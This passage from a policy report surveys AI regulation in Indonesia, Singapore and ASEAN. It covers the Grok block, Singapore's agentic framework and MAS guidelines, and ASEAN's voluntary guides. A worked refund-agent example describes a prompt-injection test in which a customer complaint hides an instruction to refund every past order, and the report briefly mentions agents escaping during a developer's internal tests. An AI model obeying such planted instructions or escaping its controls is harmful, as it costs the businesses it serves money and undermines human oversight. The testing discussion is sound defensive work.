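The January text confirms the first objection. It classes a use that "threatens" safety and human rights as unacceptable and one that "may have a significant impact" on them as high-risk, so a company could describe the same hiring tool either way. A system with a moderate effect on people fits neither the high tier nor the low one. And because any use of health data makes a system high-risk, a clinic's program for sending appointment reminders could fall in the same tier as one that diagnoses cancer. Vietnam's closed list of 46 systems has odd omissions, but a company can at least check whether its system is on it.

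Overlapping rules are a problem mostly for firms that already have a regulator. A bank that scores borrowers with AI must follow data protection law and has guidance on AI from the financial services authority, and the ethics draft would add a self-assessment. Officials say they want to coordinate these rules. *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia* (Budiman, 2026), a briefing for members of parliament, says the roadmap should make the laws on electronic transactions, personal data and copyright work together consistently rather than replace them.

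The January draft contains no full system of licences or sanctions, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ran a social scoring system. This is partly because the draft is a presidential regulation, which ranks below a statute, and under Indonesian law only parliament and regional legislatures can create criminal penalties. The Jakarta Post editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) calls executive orders and decrees "fundamentally insufficient" for a technology this consequential.

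The drafts also contain little on the most capable models. Nezar said in August that once an autonomous agent acts, "a mistake is no longer a typo you can edit". But the tiers in the January text classify uses of AI, with no separate tier for general-purpose models. Non-commercial testing and research are exempt from monitoring. A commercial laboratory in Jakarta that tested a dangerous agent would apparently not be exempt, but it would still assess the risk itself.

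### A full law, later

Officials' main reply to these complaints is that a comprehensive AI law will follow. Nezar said in July that the presidential regulation would be the initial framework, and that the government would then draft the law to fit with existing statutes and planned cybersecurity legislation. The minister, Meutya Hafid, had called AI-specific rules urgent in June (Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026)).

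Parliament may not wait for the regulation. Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*, reports that the House committee for defence and communications asked at a November meeting for an AI bill to be put on the 2027 agenda. Its deputy chair, Dave Laksono, complained that Indonesia was falling behind neighbours such as Malaysia and Singapore, although Singapore has no general AI law either. Bob Hasan, who chairs the House's legislation body, replied that the bill could go on the short-term list only if it had an academic paper, the background study that supports a bill.

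The AI bill is on the House's priority list for 2027. *DPR Setuju 64 RUU Masuk Dalam Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, Siap Dibahas* (Faisol, 2026) reports that the full House approved the list of 64 bills on 8 December, and Liputan6's *64 RUU Masuk Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, dari AI sampai Pemilu* (2026) names AI among the subjects. But the House usually finishes only a fraction of its annual list, and Dave's committee is still busy with bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting. The longer list for 2025–2029 has 210 bills, according to *Prolegnas Prioritas 2027* (Asmaaysi, 2026), so an AI bill that misses 2027 will compete with many others.

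### What binds companies now

The broadest binding statute is the Personal Data Protection Law of 2022, which resembles the European GDPR. People can object to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect them, so a loan applicant rejected by software alone has some protection. Companies must assess the impact of high-risk processing, including such automated decisions. They can send personal data abroad if the destination protects it equally well, if they have adequate binding safeguards or, failing both, if the person consents. The law also applies to organisations outside Indonesia whose conduct has legal consequences there. Administrative fines can reach 2% of annual revenue. Fabricating personal data for gain in a way that may harm others is a crime punishable by up to six years in prison, and prosecutors could try to use this provision against some deepfakes.

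Enforcement has been the law's weak point. The law requires the president to set up a data protection agency that answers to him, but the agency did not exist when the two-year transition period for companies ended in October 2024, or a year after that. Meanwhile, the communications ministry handled data protection while also promoting the digital economy. Brazil, by contrast, had a working authority that could act against Meta within days.

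The communications ministry's powers over online services are much more effective. The Constitutional Court of Indonesia has set out their legal basis. Article 40 of the electronic information law, amended in 2016, lets the government cut off access to unlawful content. A 2019 government regulation defines the categories of unlawful content, and Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 sets the procedure for blocking it. The ministry does not need a court order first.

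Regulation 5 also requires private online services to register with the ministry, including foreign ones with no office in Indonesia. On 30 July 2022 the ministry blocked eight services that had not registered, including PayPal, Yahoo, Epic Games and the games store Steam, according to a court brief by the International Commission of Jurists (2023), a human rights organisation. Most of the best-known services registered and were back within days. The brief was part of a lawsuit that individuals and civil society groups brought against the minister over the blocks.

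### The Grok block

In early January 2026 people were using Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexual images, and some of its output showed scantily clad children. The ministry initially found that Grok had no explicit and adequate settings to prevent pornography made from real photos, according to Literasi Hukum, an Indonesian legal news site. On 8 January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers while it tried to fix its safeguards.

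The ministry did not consider this enough. On 10 January it suspended Grok and summoned officials from X, the social network that offers it. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that day that Meutya called non-consensual sexual deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights". Indonesia was the first country to deny access to Grok. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) counts the two as the first countries to take action against the chatbot over deepfakes.

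The state broadcaster RRI confirms in *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* that the legal basis was Regulation 5. Article 9 requires operators to keep prohibited material off their systems and not to help spread it. Musk instead blamed users, writing that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

As in India, the dispute is over whether the operator of a generative system is only an intermediary. Regulation 5 can free a platform from liability for what its users post if it moderates content, removes prohibited material and gives the authorities information about users. Literasi Hukum's *Intermediary Liability Issue* points out that the case is harder when a platform also supplies the tool that makes the content. The ministry could avoid the question because blocking a service did not require it to prove in court that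 X was liable for any particular image.

X sent the ministry a written commitment, and on 1 February the ministry announced that it was restoring access. The company listed stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and incident-response procedures, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of supervising online services, said the ministry could re-evaluate the decision at any time, MARKETECH APAC reports.

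### How much leverage this gives Indonesia

The ministry got a foreign AI developer to negotiate within three weeks, without an AI law, a fine or a lawsuit. Indonesia is the world's fourth most populous country, and X has many users there. Indonesia avoids the uncertainty over how far Vietnam's law reaches foreign suppliers, because the ministry can act against any service that Indonesians can open on their phones.

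The block's effect on Grok's safety is harder to judge. xAI had begun restricting its image tools two days earlier, and regulators from Europe to Asia were condemning the company or opening inquiries. Indonesia probably added pressure, but xAI had many other reasons to change the product. The ministry described X's promises only in general terms. Indonesia has no public body that routinely tests AI models to check whether such promises are kept, so "strict supervision" may mean waiting for new images to appear.

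Blocking is also crude. It cut off everyone who used Grok to write emails or check facts, and the ministry could not use it to demand test results or fine X for each violation. A longer block of an American company might cause friction under Indonesia's trade agreement with the United States. Officials also decide for themselves what counts as prohibited content. In the October dispute over forest fires, a senior ministry official said that criticism of the government is free expression, but Regulation 5 also covers content that "disturbs the public", which can be interpreted very broadly.

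The power to block is of little use against frontier risk. It works when harm appears in a public service whose owner wants Indonesian customers. It would not stop anyone from downloading a model's weights and running them privately, and it does not affect a model that a company trains in a data centre on Batam, the Indonesian island near Singapore, for customers elsewhere. It also does not help with accidents during a developer's internal tests, such as OpenAI's in July.

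## Singapore: voluntary frameworks backed by testing and narrow laws

Singapore has no general AI law, and its government has not published a draft of one. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and also promotes the technology industry, publishes voluntary frameworks for companies and tools for testing their systems. Parliament has passed narrow laws against particular harms that worried the government. Older statutes on personal data, crime and consumer rights also apply to AI.

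Singapore did not join Indonesia and Malaysia in blocking Grok in January 2026. The next month a member of parliament asked whether IMDA would now require content filters and watermarks, and how the government would audit AI models against its framework. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) announced no such requirement or audit in its reply. It said that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing and that it would update its policies as they matured.

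### The frameworks of 2020, 2024 and 2026

The Model AI Governance Framework of 2020, which expanded the 2019 edition, helps companies decide how closely people should supervise an AI system. A company weighs how likely the system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. A shop's product recommendations can run unsupervised, while a tool that suggests medical diagnoses should leave the decision to a doctor. The framework also covers responsibility within the company, data quality and communication with customers.

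IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it set up, published a version for generative AI in May 2024. It covers nine areas, including incident reporting, security, testing by outsiders and ways to trace the origin of content. Unlike the 2020 text, it discusses the companies that train models at length. It suggests dividing responsibility in advance between them and the firms that build on their models, as cloud providers and their customers do, and it proposes disclosures similar to food labels. Developers of the most capable models have no legal duty to follow it, and Singapore has no computing threshold like Europe's.

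The newest framework covers AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making payments or changing records. The minister, Josephine Teo, launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026. IMDA had a new version ready by 20 May, after more than 60 companies commented, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). The update includes case studies from PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google, and gives more advice on agents that work together, agents bought from other firms, and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

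### A refund agent under the agentic framework

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent would read a customer's complaint, look up the order, decide whether the shop's policy allows a refund and send the money. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the framework's four dimensions.

**Assessing and bounding the risks.** The shop decides whether refunds are a suitable job for an agent, then limits the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. It might let the agent see only the order in question and refund only the card used for the purchase, up to S$100. It would also need a daily limit, because the agent could otherwise make any number of S$100 refunds. The framework does not set these figures, so a careless shop could set them too high.

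**Making people accountable.** The shop names the staff responsible for the agent and chooses the points at which a person must approve its actions. In May, MDDI (2026) told Parliament that organisations should not let high-stakes or irreversible actions go ahead without human review. A S$40 refund to a card probably needs no review, but a S$3,000 refund to a new bank account does, since a fraudster could empty the account within minutes. An employee who has approved 500 correct recommendations in a row may barely look at the next one, so the shop should occasionally check whether its reviewers ever reject a recommendation.

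**Technical controls.** The shop tests the agent before launch and restricts it to approved services. One test is a complaint with a hidden instruction to ignore the shop's policy and refund every past order. The agent may obey because language models read instructions and customers' messages as the same kind of text. The spending limit from the first step caps the loss if the test misses something. After launch, the shop monitors what the agent does.

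**User responsibility.** The shop tells customers at the start that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and what data it can see. It also trains the staff who work with the agent. These steps are useful mainly if an unhappy customer can reach a person.

The framework still applies to the shop if it buys its agent from a software company, even though the shop may know little about how the agent works. The May update addresses this case, but the shop's main protection is its contract with the supplier.

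A shop would not break any rule just by ignoring all of this. A customer wrongly refused a refund could still go to the Small Claims Tribunals, which hear most consumer claims of up to S$20,000 (about $15,600), and the data protection regulator could act if the agent leaked addresses. These remedies apply after the harm is done, while the framework's advice is mostly about preventing it.

### What AI Verify tests

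AI Verify, which IMDA launched in 2022, is a free toolkit that lets a company check an AI system against 11 principles. Three of them (fairness, explainability and robustness) have technical tests. For a loan-scoring model, the software can compare how often the model wrongly rejects men and women, show which facts about an applicant most affect the score, and measure how far accuracy falls when the data contain errors. For the other principles, such as accountability and human oversight, the company answers questions about its procedures and points to documents as evidence.

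The company runs the toolkit on its own computers with its own test data, and gets a report it can show to customers. The government does not see the model or sign off the result. AI Verify has no pass mark, because IMDA left ethical standards to others. If a report showed that a lender wrongly rejects 9% of women and 6% of men, the lender or its regulator would have to decide whether that gap is acceptable. A good report is therefore evidence about one version of a system on one set of data, and does not certify that the system is safe, unbiased or legal.

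The original tests work on programs that sort or predict, but not on chatbots. In 2024 IMDA released another toolkit, Project Moonshot, for language models. It puts standard sets of questions to a model and helps testers attack it with hostile prompts. A separate starter kit for applications built on language models covers risks such as invented answers, data leaks and manipulation by users. These risks match the refund agent's likely failures fairly well, but an agent can also give a sensible answer and then do harm by taking a wrong action. IMDA said in January that it was developing guidelines for testing agents.

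A 2025 pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The main lessons were that companies often had no suitable test data, that checking only the final answer missed errors in earlier steps, and that using one language model to grade another required care. Outside testing is more credible than self-assessment, but the company being tested still chooses whether to take part and has a say in what is tested.

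Singapore also has an AI Safety Institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, which researches testing methods and joins other countries in testing models. It cannot require developers to submit models. In April 2026 IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, the government's trade and standards agency, proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). If the standard is widely adopted, customers in Germany or Japan could accept tests done in Singapore, which would give exporters a commercial reason to test.

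### What is binding

MDDI regularly tells members of parliament that existing laws already cover many AI risks. This table lists the main laws, along with two documents that people sometimes mistake for law.

| Instrument | Who it covers | What it does about AI | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act 2012 | Private organisations | Limits the use of personal data, including in training | Fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of Singapore turnover, whichever is higher |
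| Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 | Online services and their users | Lets the authorities order the removal of scams and other criminal content | Criminal penalties for disobeying an order |
| Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024 | Anyone who publishes election content online | Bans realistic fakes of candidates | Fines, and prison for individuals |
| Workplace Fairness Act | Employers | Bans discrimination, whether or not software made the decision | Passed, but not yet in force |
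| Central bank's AI guidelines, 2026 | Financial institutions | Set out how to manage AI risk | No fines; affect how the central bank supervises a firm |
| Chatbot transparency guidelines, 2026 | Organisations that offer chatbots | Suggest what to tell users | Voluntary |

Singapore's data protection law restricts AI developers less than Brazil's does. Companies normally need consent to use personal data, but not if the data is publicly available, which can include open social media posts. Singapore's regulator would therefore have had much weaker grounds than Brazil's for stopping Meta from training on public posts. A company may also use data it already holds to improve its products, within limits, and official guidance from 2024 explains how this can apply to building AI systems. The law does not give people a right to contest a decision that software made alone. In July 2026 the regulator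 issued guidelines on personal data in generative AI, according to Singapore Business Review's *PDCP sets guardrails for personal data in GenAI development* (2026).

The election law is narrow, covering one kind of content for a few weeks at a time. From the day the government calls an election until polls close, nobody may publish online election content that uses AI or other digital tools to make a candidate appear to say or do something they did not. The ban applies only if the content is realistic enough for some people to believe it, so an obvious cartoon is legal. Candidates can ask the authorities to review a video, and officials can order people and platforms to take it down. A social media company that disobeys can be fined up to S$1 million. The law first applied in the general election of May 2025.

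Platforms have duties all year round under online safety law. A 2023 code of practice requires the largest social media services to limit users' exposure to harmful content such as sexual and violent material. In 2025 Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act so that victims of abuse can seek help from a new Online Safety Commission. Conventus Law, a legal news site, expected the commission to be set up by June 2026 and to deal with AI-enabled harassment, among other harms. In September 2025 the police used the Online Criminal Harms Act to order Meta to do more against Facebook scams that impersonated government leaders, or risk a fine of S$1 million.

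Unlike India and Vietnam, Singapore has no general duty to label AI-generated content. In August, member of parliament Alex Yeo asked about labelling rules like those in the EU Act, and MDDI (2026) replied only that the government regularly assesses its rules.

### The central bank's guidelines

On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, issued AI risk management guidelines for all the banks, insurers and investment firms it supervises. The guidelines cover every form of AI. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that boards and senior managers must be clear about who is responsible for AI risks, and that firms should manage those risks from an AI system's development to its retirement, doing more where the risk is greater. *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI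 under new MAS guidelines* (CNA, 2026) adds that a firm is accountable for AI that a supplier develops or runs for it.

The parts of the guidelines on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over each system's life cycle and on staff skills apply a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

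MAS calls the contents "supervisory expectations", which fall somewhere between hard and soft law. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence and does not lead to a fine. But MAS considers compliance when judging how risky a firm is, and that judgement can be costly. After repeated outages at DBS, the country's largest bank, MAS made it hold more capital in 2023. A bank that ignored the AI guidelines could reasonably fear something similar, so banks will probably treat them much like law, whereas the online shop with the refund agent has no such supervisor.

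MAS can also issue binding notices. Its existing notice on technology requires banks to report serious system failures within an hour of discovering them. Under that notice, a bank would have to report a crash of its payment system caused by its refund agent, but it might not have to report a thousand wrongly approved refunds if every system was running normally.

### Training on copyrighted works

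Singapore's copyright law is among the most favourable in the world for AI developers. An exception in the Copyright Act of 2021 lets anyone copy works for "computational data analysis", which includes using them to improve a computer program. It applies to commercial companies, requires no payment and gives authors no way to opt out. Contracts cannot override it, so a website's terms cannot prohibit data mining that the exception allows.

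The exception applies only if the developer has lawful access to the work, which rules out bypassing a paywall. The developer may use the copies only for analysis, and may share them only to let others check the results or to do joint research. The Act gives the example of a program that learns to recognise images, and no court has settled how far the exception covers models that write novels or songs. A model's output can still infringe copyright if it reproduces a protected song.

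This is close to the opposite of Brazil's Bill 2338, which would make developers pay for the works they use. In 2024 IMDA asked local writers to let it train a national language model on their work, and many refused. The exception may have made the request legally unnecessary for published work that the developers could lawfully read.

### Why Singapore prefers this approach

One argument for voluntary frameworks in Singapore is that officials don't yet know what to require. In its reply to Alex Yeo in July, MDDI (2026) described sector guidelines as a source of feedback for regulators as they consider future policies. Under this approach, the government publishes advice, sees what companies manage to do, and legislates later if it has to. The usual argument, speed, is weaker in Singapore because the government can also legislate quickly. IMDA revised its advice on agents within four months,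 but the governing party has a large majority, and Parliament passed the election deepfake law about five weeks after the government introduced it.

Trade is another reason. Most firms based in Singapore sell abroad and already have to meet foreign rules. A Singaporean AI act would add another set of requirements for a small market. IMDA has instead mapped AI Verify onto the American government's AI risk framework and an international standard, so that companies can reuse the work. Singapore also wants foreign firms to put their regional headquarters and laboratories there, and its light rules on data and copyright help attract them.

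Singapore also has less leverage over foreign developers than its neighbours. Indonesia can threaten them with the loss of a huge market. Singapore could block a chatbot too, and its online safety law allows blocking in some cases, but a developer could do without its Singaporean users. Singapore cooperates with companies partly by choice and partly because its small size limits what it can demand.

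### Rules for the willing

Critics of voluntary rules worry that they reach only the companies that would have behaved well anyway, and the evidence on take-up partly supports them. Besides the companies that commented on the agentic framework, 24 firms, mainly banks, insurers and capital market companies, helped to write a handbook on AI risk for MAS. The law firm Rajah & Tann contributed some of the additions to the agentic framework and then advertised the new version to clients in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. These contributions show real interest, but companies like Google and PwC have compliance departments and reputations to protect, and taking part in a consultation does not mean that a company has changed its products. Companies do not have to register their agents or report whether they follow the framework, so the government has no reliable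 count of those that do.

In May, Patrick Tay, a member of parliament from the labour movement, asked for risk assessments, human oversight and penalties for employers that use AI, in place of voluntary frameworks. According to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Strengthening Safeguards for Employment-Related AI* (2026), the government was monitoring AI adoption and countries had taken different approaches. Two months later, MDDI pointed to the Workplace Fairness Act. That law will help an applicant who can show that software rejected her because of her age or race, but not one rejected because the software misread her CV.

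Information on AI incidents in Singapore is limited. By early October the government knew of no cyberattack by an unsupervised AI agent on its own agencies, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). This covers only government agencies and attacks that someone noticed. Singaporean companies must report serious data breaches, and banks must report system failures, but there is no general duty to report AI incidents. Laboratories in Singapore also don't have to check before a test whether their agents could escape, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The Computer Misuse Act punishes people who knowingly gain unauthorised access to computers, so it is poorly suited to accidents.

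The government can fairly reply that binding rules would not reach everyone either. In October, Teo pointed out that companies use content filters, identity checks and testing before release, but that malicious users can turn to openly available models instead, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026). A law requiring better filters on commercial chatbots would not stop those users, but it would still protect the job applicant and the shop's customers, who are dealing with ordinary businesses that regulators can find and fine.

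### Signs of a move towards binding duties

Members of parliament from both the governing party and the opposition have pressed the government to go further. In May, Sylvia Lim, who chairs the opposition Workers' Party, asked what would turn the agentic framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI did not say. Its July reply was a little more specific, stating that the need for regulation depends on how a technology is used, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. MDDI gave the same answer in September, when Cassandra Lee asked about IMDA's new guidelines on chatbots. The guidelines ask organisations to explain their chatbots' capabilities, limits and safeguards, and MDDI (2026) confirmed that they are a "voluntary baseline".

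Ministers' language became firmer in the autumn, after American AI companies called for slower development. On 17 September Teo wrote that people trust civil aviation because of hundreds or even thousands of standards and regulations, and that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI". Unlike Singapore's voluntary AI frameworks, aviation safety rules are mandatory. In October she told Parliament that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses as systems become more autonomous.

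K. Shanmugam, the minister responsible for national security, said on 13 October that Singapore and several other countries had also asked frontier AI companies for more transparency and cooperation, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). Singapore has to ask because it has no law that would compel a developer in San Francisco to warn it of a dangerous model.

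The government is building infrastructure for AI agents before it decides what duties to impose. Tin Pei Ling, a governing party member, proposed a national registry that would let anyone check an agent's identity and authority. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, the senior minister of state, replied on 4 November that she supported the aim, but did not commit to a registry. IMDA is working with Google, Cloudflare and others to identify agents through the internet's domain name system, and the government's technology agency is building an internal registry that links each public sector agent to a responsible officer. MAS is developing a system that would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and keep records for auditors.

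These measures have not led to an AI bill. The first binding duty is most likely to come in finance, because MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents. If MAS decides that guidance is too weak, it can issue a binding notice without waiting for Parliament.

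## ASEAN: guidance that binds no member

ASEAN's main text on AI, a 2024 guide for companies, is voluntary and borrows heavily from Singapore's framework. The one agreement that will bind governments covers digital trade, and ministers signed it only in November 2026.

| Text | Date | Mainly for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model contractual clauses | January 2021 | Companies that send personal data abroad | Voluntary, but binding on firms that sign them |
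| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | February 2024 | Companies | Voluntary |
| Expansion on generative AI | January 2025 | Policymakers | Voluntary |
| Responsible AI Roadmap 2025–2030 | 2025 | Governments | Voluntary |
| AI Safety Network | Declaration in October 2025 | Governments and experts | Voluntary |
| Digital Economy Framework Agreement | Signed in November 2026 | Governments | Binding from about May 2027 |

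### Why ASEAN rarely writes binding rules

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in 1967, a year after Indonesia ended an armed campaign against Malaysia. The founders did not want their neighbours interfering in their internal affairs, and non-interference became a central principle of the bloc. Under the ASEAN Charter, in force since 2008, members make decisions by consultation and consensus.

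ASEAN has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025, and any one of them can block a proposal because ASEAN decides by consensus. In July 2012 the foreign ministers ended their annual meeting without a joint statement for the first time in 45 years, because Cambodia, the chair, would not accept wording on the South China Sea. If a member seriously breaches the Charter, the case goes to the leaders' summit, which also decides by consensus. The leaders show no sign of wanting to change this. In the chair's statement of their May 2026 summit, ASEAN (2026) again described "dialogue and consultation" as the main way to deal with differences.

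ASEAN's drafters tend to leave out anything that one government might refuse, which in AI includes subjects such as police surveillance and political speech. A regional ban on live facial recognition would need the consent of Vietnam, whose law lets officials use some systems that the EU forbids. ASEAN has no equivalent of the European Commission or the EU's court. Its secretariat in Jakarta organises meetings and monitors progress, but it cannot fine a company or sue a government. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas an ASEAN text usually has legal effect in a country only if that country writes it into its own law.

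### The 2024 Guide

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics at a meeting in Singapore on 1–2 February 2024. The guide is based on seven principles, including transparency, fairness, security and accountability (ASEAN, 2024). It covers commercial and non-military uses of "traditional" AI, such as programs that sort or predict, according to The ASEAN Magazine's *A Business-friendly ASEAN Guide for AI Ethics and Governance*. It does not replace any member's laws, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* notes.

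The practical part has four components, which a private hospital group in Manila could apply to software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first. Under internal governance, the group would put named managers in charge of the software. Under the level of human involvement, a nurse or doctor should confirm each ranking, because a wrong one could kill someone. Operations management covers the quality of the patient data, testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. Under communication, the group would tell patients that software helps to rank them and give them a way to object. If the group did none of this, it would break no ASEAN rule, although Philippine privacy and medical law would still apply.

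These four components have the same headings as Singapore's 2020 framework. The Guide's risk assessment template is also adapted from a Singaporean document, according to the National Law Review. ASEAN expanded Singapore's two broad principles into seven and added recommendations that governments train workers, support startups, fund research and raise public awareness of AI. The recommendations do not include passing an AI law.

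At the regional level, the Guide recommended setting up a working group on AI governance and adapting the guidance for generative AI, and ASEAN did both. ASEAN therefore has a good record on the tasks its own officials could carry out. It is much harder to know how many companies changed their practices, since none has to report.

### Lobbying over the text

European officials wanted Asian governments to go further. Reuters reported in July 2023 that the EU and its member states had sent officials to talk to at least ten of them, including Singapore and the Philippines, about adopting rules like the EU's, but had received a lukewarm response. The rules would have included requirements to disclose copyrighted training material and AI-generated content.

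Companies had more direct access to the ASEAN text. In October 2023 Reuters reported that a confidential draft had gone to Meta, IBM, Google and other firms for comment. Unlike the EU's draft law, the ASEAN draft had no category of unacceptable risk, and it asked companies to take cultural differences between countries into account. An IBM executive in Asia welcomed how close it was to the American government's voluntary AI framework.

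The final Guide suited the companies well. ASEAN's own magazine called it "business-friendly", and a bulletin from ASEAN (2024) described the approach as market-driven. But lobbying probably made less difference than this suggests, because the companies were mostly defending what ASEAN was likely to do anyway. Singapore had published the framework behind the Guide in 2019 and 2020, before the EU proposed the AI Act, and a binding code would have needed the consent of every member.

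Microsoft and Google are still involved as partners of the working group, along with the United States, China and the EU, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*. European companies have lobbied for something rather different from what European officials wanted. In March 2025 the EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European multinationals in the region, proposed wording for the digital trade agreement and asked for legal clarity and "business-friendly regulations". These firms wanted binding rules on governments to keep digital trade open more than they wanted binding rules on AI.

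### Generative AI and the Roadmap

ASEAN published the generative AI expansion on 17 January 2025, less than a year after the Guide. It addresses six risks that ASEAN had already identified, including false answers, deepfakes, privacy and bias. The Phnom Penh Post's *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (2025) reports that the expansion also discusses frontier and systemic risks from advanced models, though such models were not yet widespread in the region.

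The document makes nine policy recommendations on topics such as incident reporting and testing. Baker McKenzie found them generally similar to Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI. ASEAN (2025) illustrates them with four cases: the Vietnamese language model PhoGPT, a Thai equivalent, ThaiLLM, an internal programme at the consultancy Accenture, and Singapore's testing toolkit, Project Moonshot.

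The Responsible AI Roadmap, also from 2025, is for governments. In his *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026), ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, described it as a set of practical tools that help member states put responsible AI into practice. The Roadmap runs to 2030, and the planned safety network is meant to help carry it out. A government that does nothing under the Roadmap faces no penalty.

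### Contract clauses that firms can sign

ASEAN's least known text on the subject, its model contractual clauses for sending personal data across borders, may be the most useful to companies. The digital ministers approved two sets in January 2021, one for a company that sends data to a supplier working on its behalf and one for a company that sends data to another firm for that firm's own purposes.

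Suppose a Thai hotel chain hires a Singaporean company to run its booking chatbot. If they adopt the first set of clauses, the Singaporean company promises to use guests' data only as the hotel chain instructs, to protect it and to report leaks. It could not use guests' messages to train a chatbot for a rival hotel. The clauses are not binding until both firms sign them, but a court can then enforce them like any other contract, so the hotel chain could sue for a breach.

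Firms may adapt the ASEAN clauses but must use the EU's equivalent unaltered. This flexibility makes the ASEAN clauses easier to use in countries with very different privacy laws, but it can also weaken them. For instance, firms can leave out the terms that would let the hotel's guests enforce the contract themselves. ASEAN and the European Commission have published a joint guide comparing the two sets, which helps companies that trade in both regions.

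Singapore's data protection regulator accepts ASEAN's model contractual clauses as a way to meet its rules on data transfers. Indonesian law allows transfers with adequate binding safeguards, which a signed contract might provide. A Vietnamese company that signed the clauses would still have to file its transfer assessment with the Ministry of Public Security, because a contract cannot override national law.

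### The AI Safety Network

On 26 October 2025, at their summit in Kuala Lumpur, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on a voluntary, non-binding ASEAN AI Safety Network, known as AI SAFE. The network will share knowledge, coordinate research, build members' skills and help governments develop safeguards, according to CADE Project's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. CADE Project highlights the declaration's concerns about misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven technical capacity. The plan includes no power to demand models from developers or to test models without the developers' consent.

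The declaration left the budget and working arrangements to ministers. Malaysia, which proposed the network, was to report back with a formal plan. In January 2026 the digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).

The launch of the ASEAN AI Safety Network has slipped. In August 2025 the plan was for a first rollout by early 2026, according to The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025). By December 2025, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) gave only the year. In July 2026 Kao promised in Shanghai that ASEAN would formally establish the network "within this year". As far as public reports show, it had not done so by early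 December 2026.

The obvious occasion to launch the network was the 49th ASEAN Summit, held in Manila from 15 to 17 November. *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, covered the digital trade agreement but not the network, and Xinhua's closing report did not mention AI. Both reports are short, so they are weak evidence that no launch took place. But a launch would have been an easy success for the leaders to publicise, and the network's secretariat could hardly be doing much without one.

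At the summit, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops or who governs it, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN* (2026). The leaders had also planned to adopt a declaration on helping small businesses grow with AI, a priority of the Philippine chair.

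### The binding agreement: data more than AI

Ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026, after three years of negotiations. It is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, and it will replace a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, reports that it will enter into force 180 days after the signing. That would be mid-May 2027, though officials speak of "early 2027".

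The agreement contains common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It also bans import duties on digital transmissions such as software downloads, according to techUK's *ASEAN Concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* (2026). It is meant to make data transfers between members easier and more predictable, but members can move at different speeds. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that ready countries could open up data flows in particular sectors, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. Others could join later, he said.

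This flexibility probably made the agreement possible, but it also limits the agreement's effect. A bank might soon be able to send data more easily between Singapore and another willing member. Vietnam could stay out of such an arrangement, or argue that its transfer assessments protect national security. The agreement is therefore unlikely to remove the region's strictest data rules, even though companies would benefit most from their removal.

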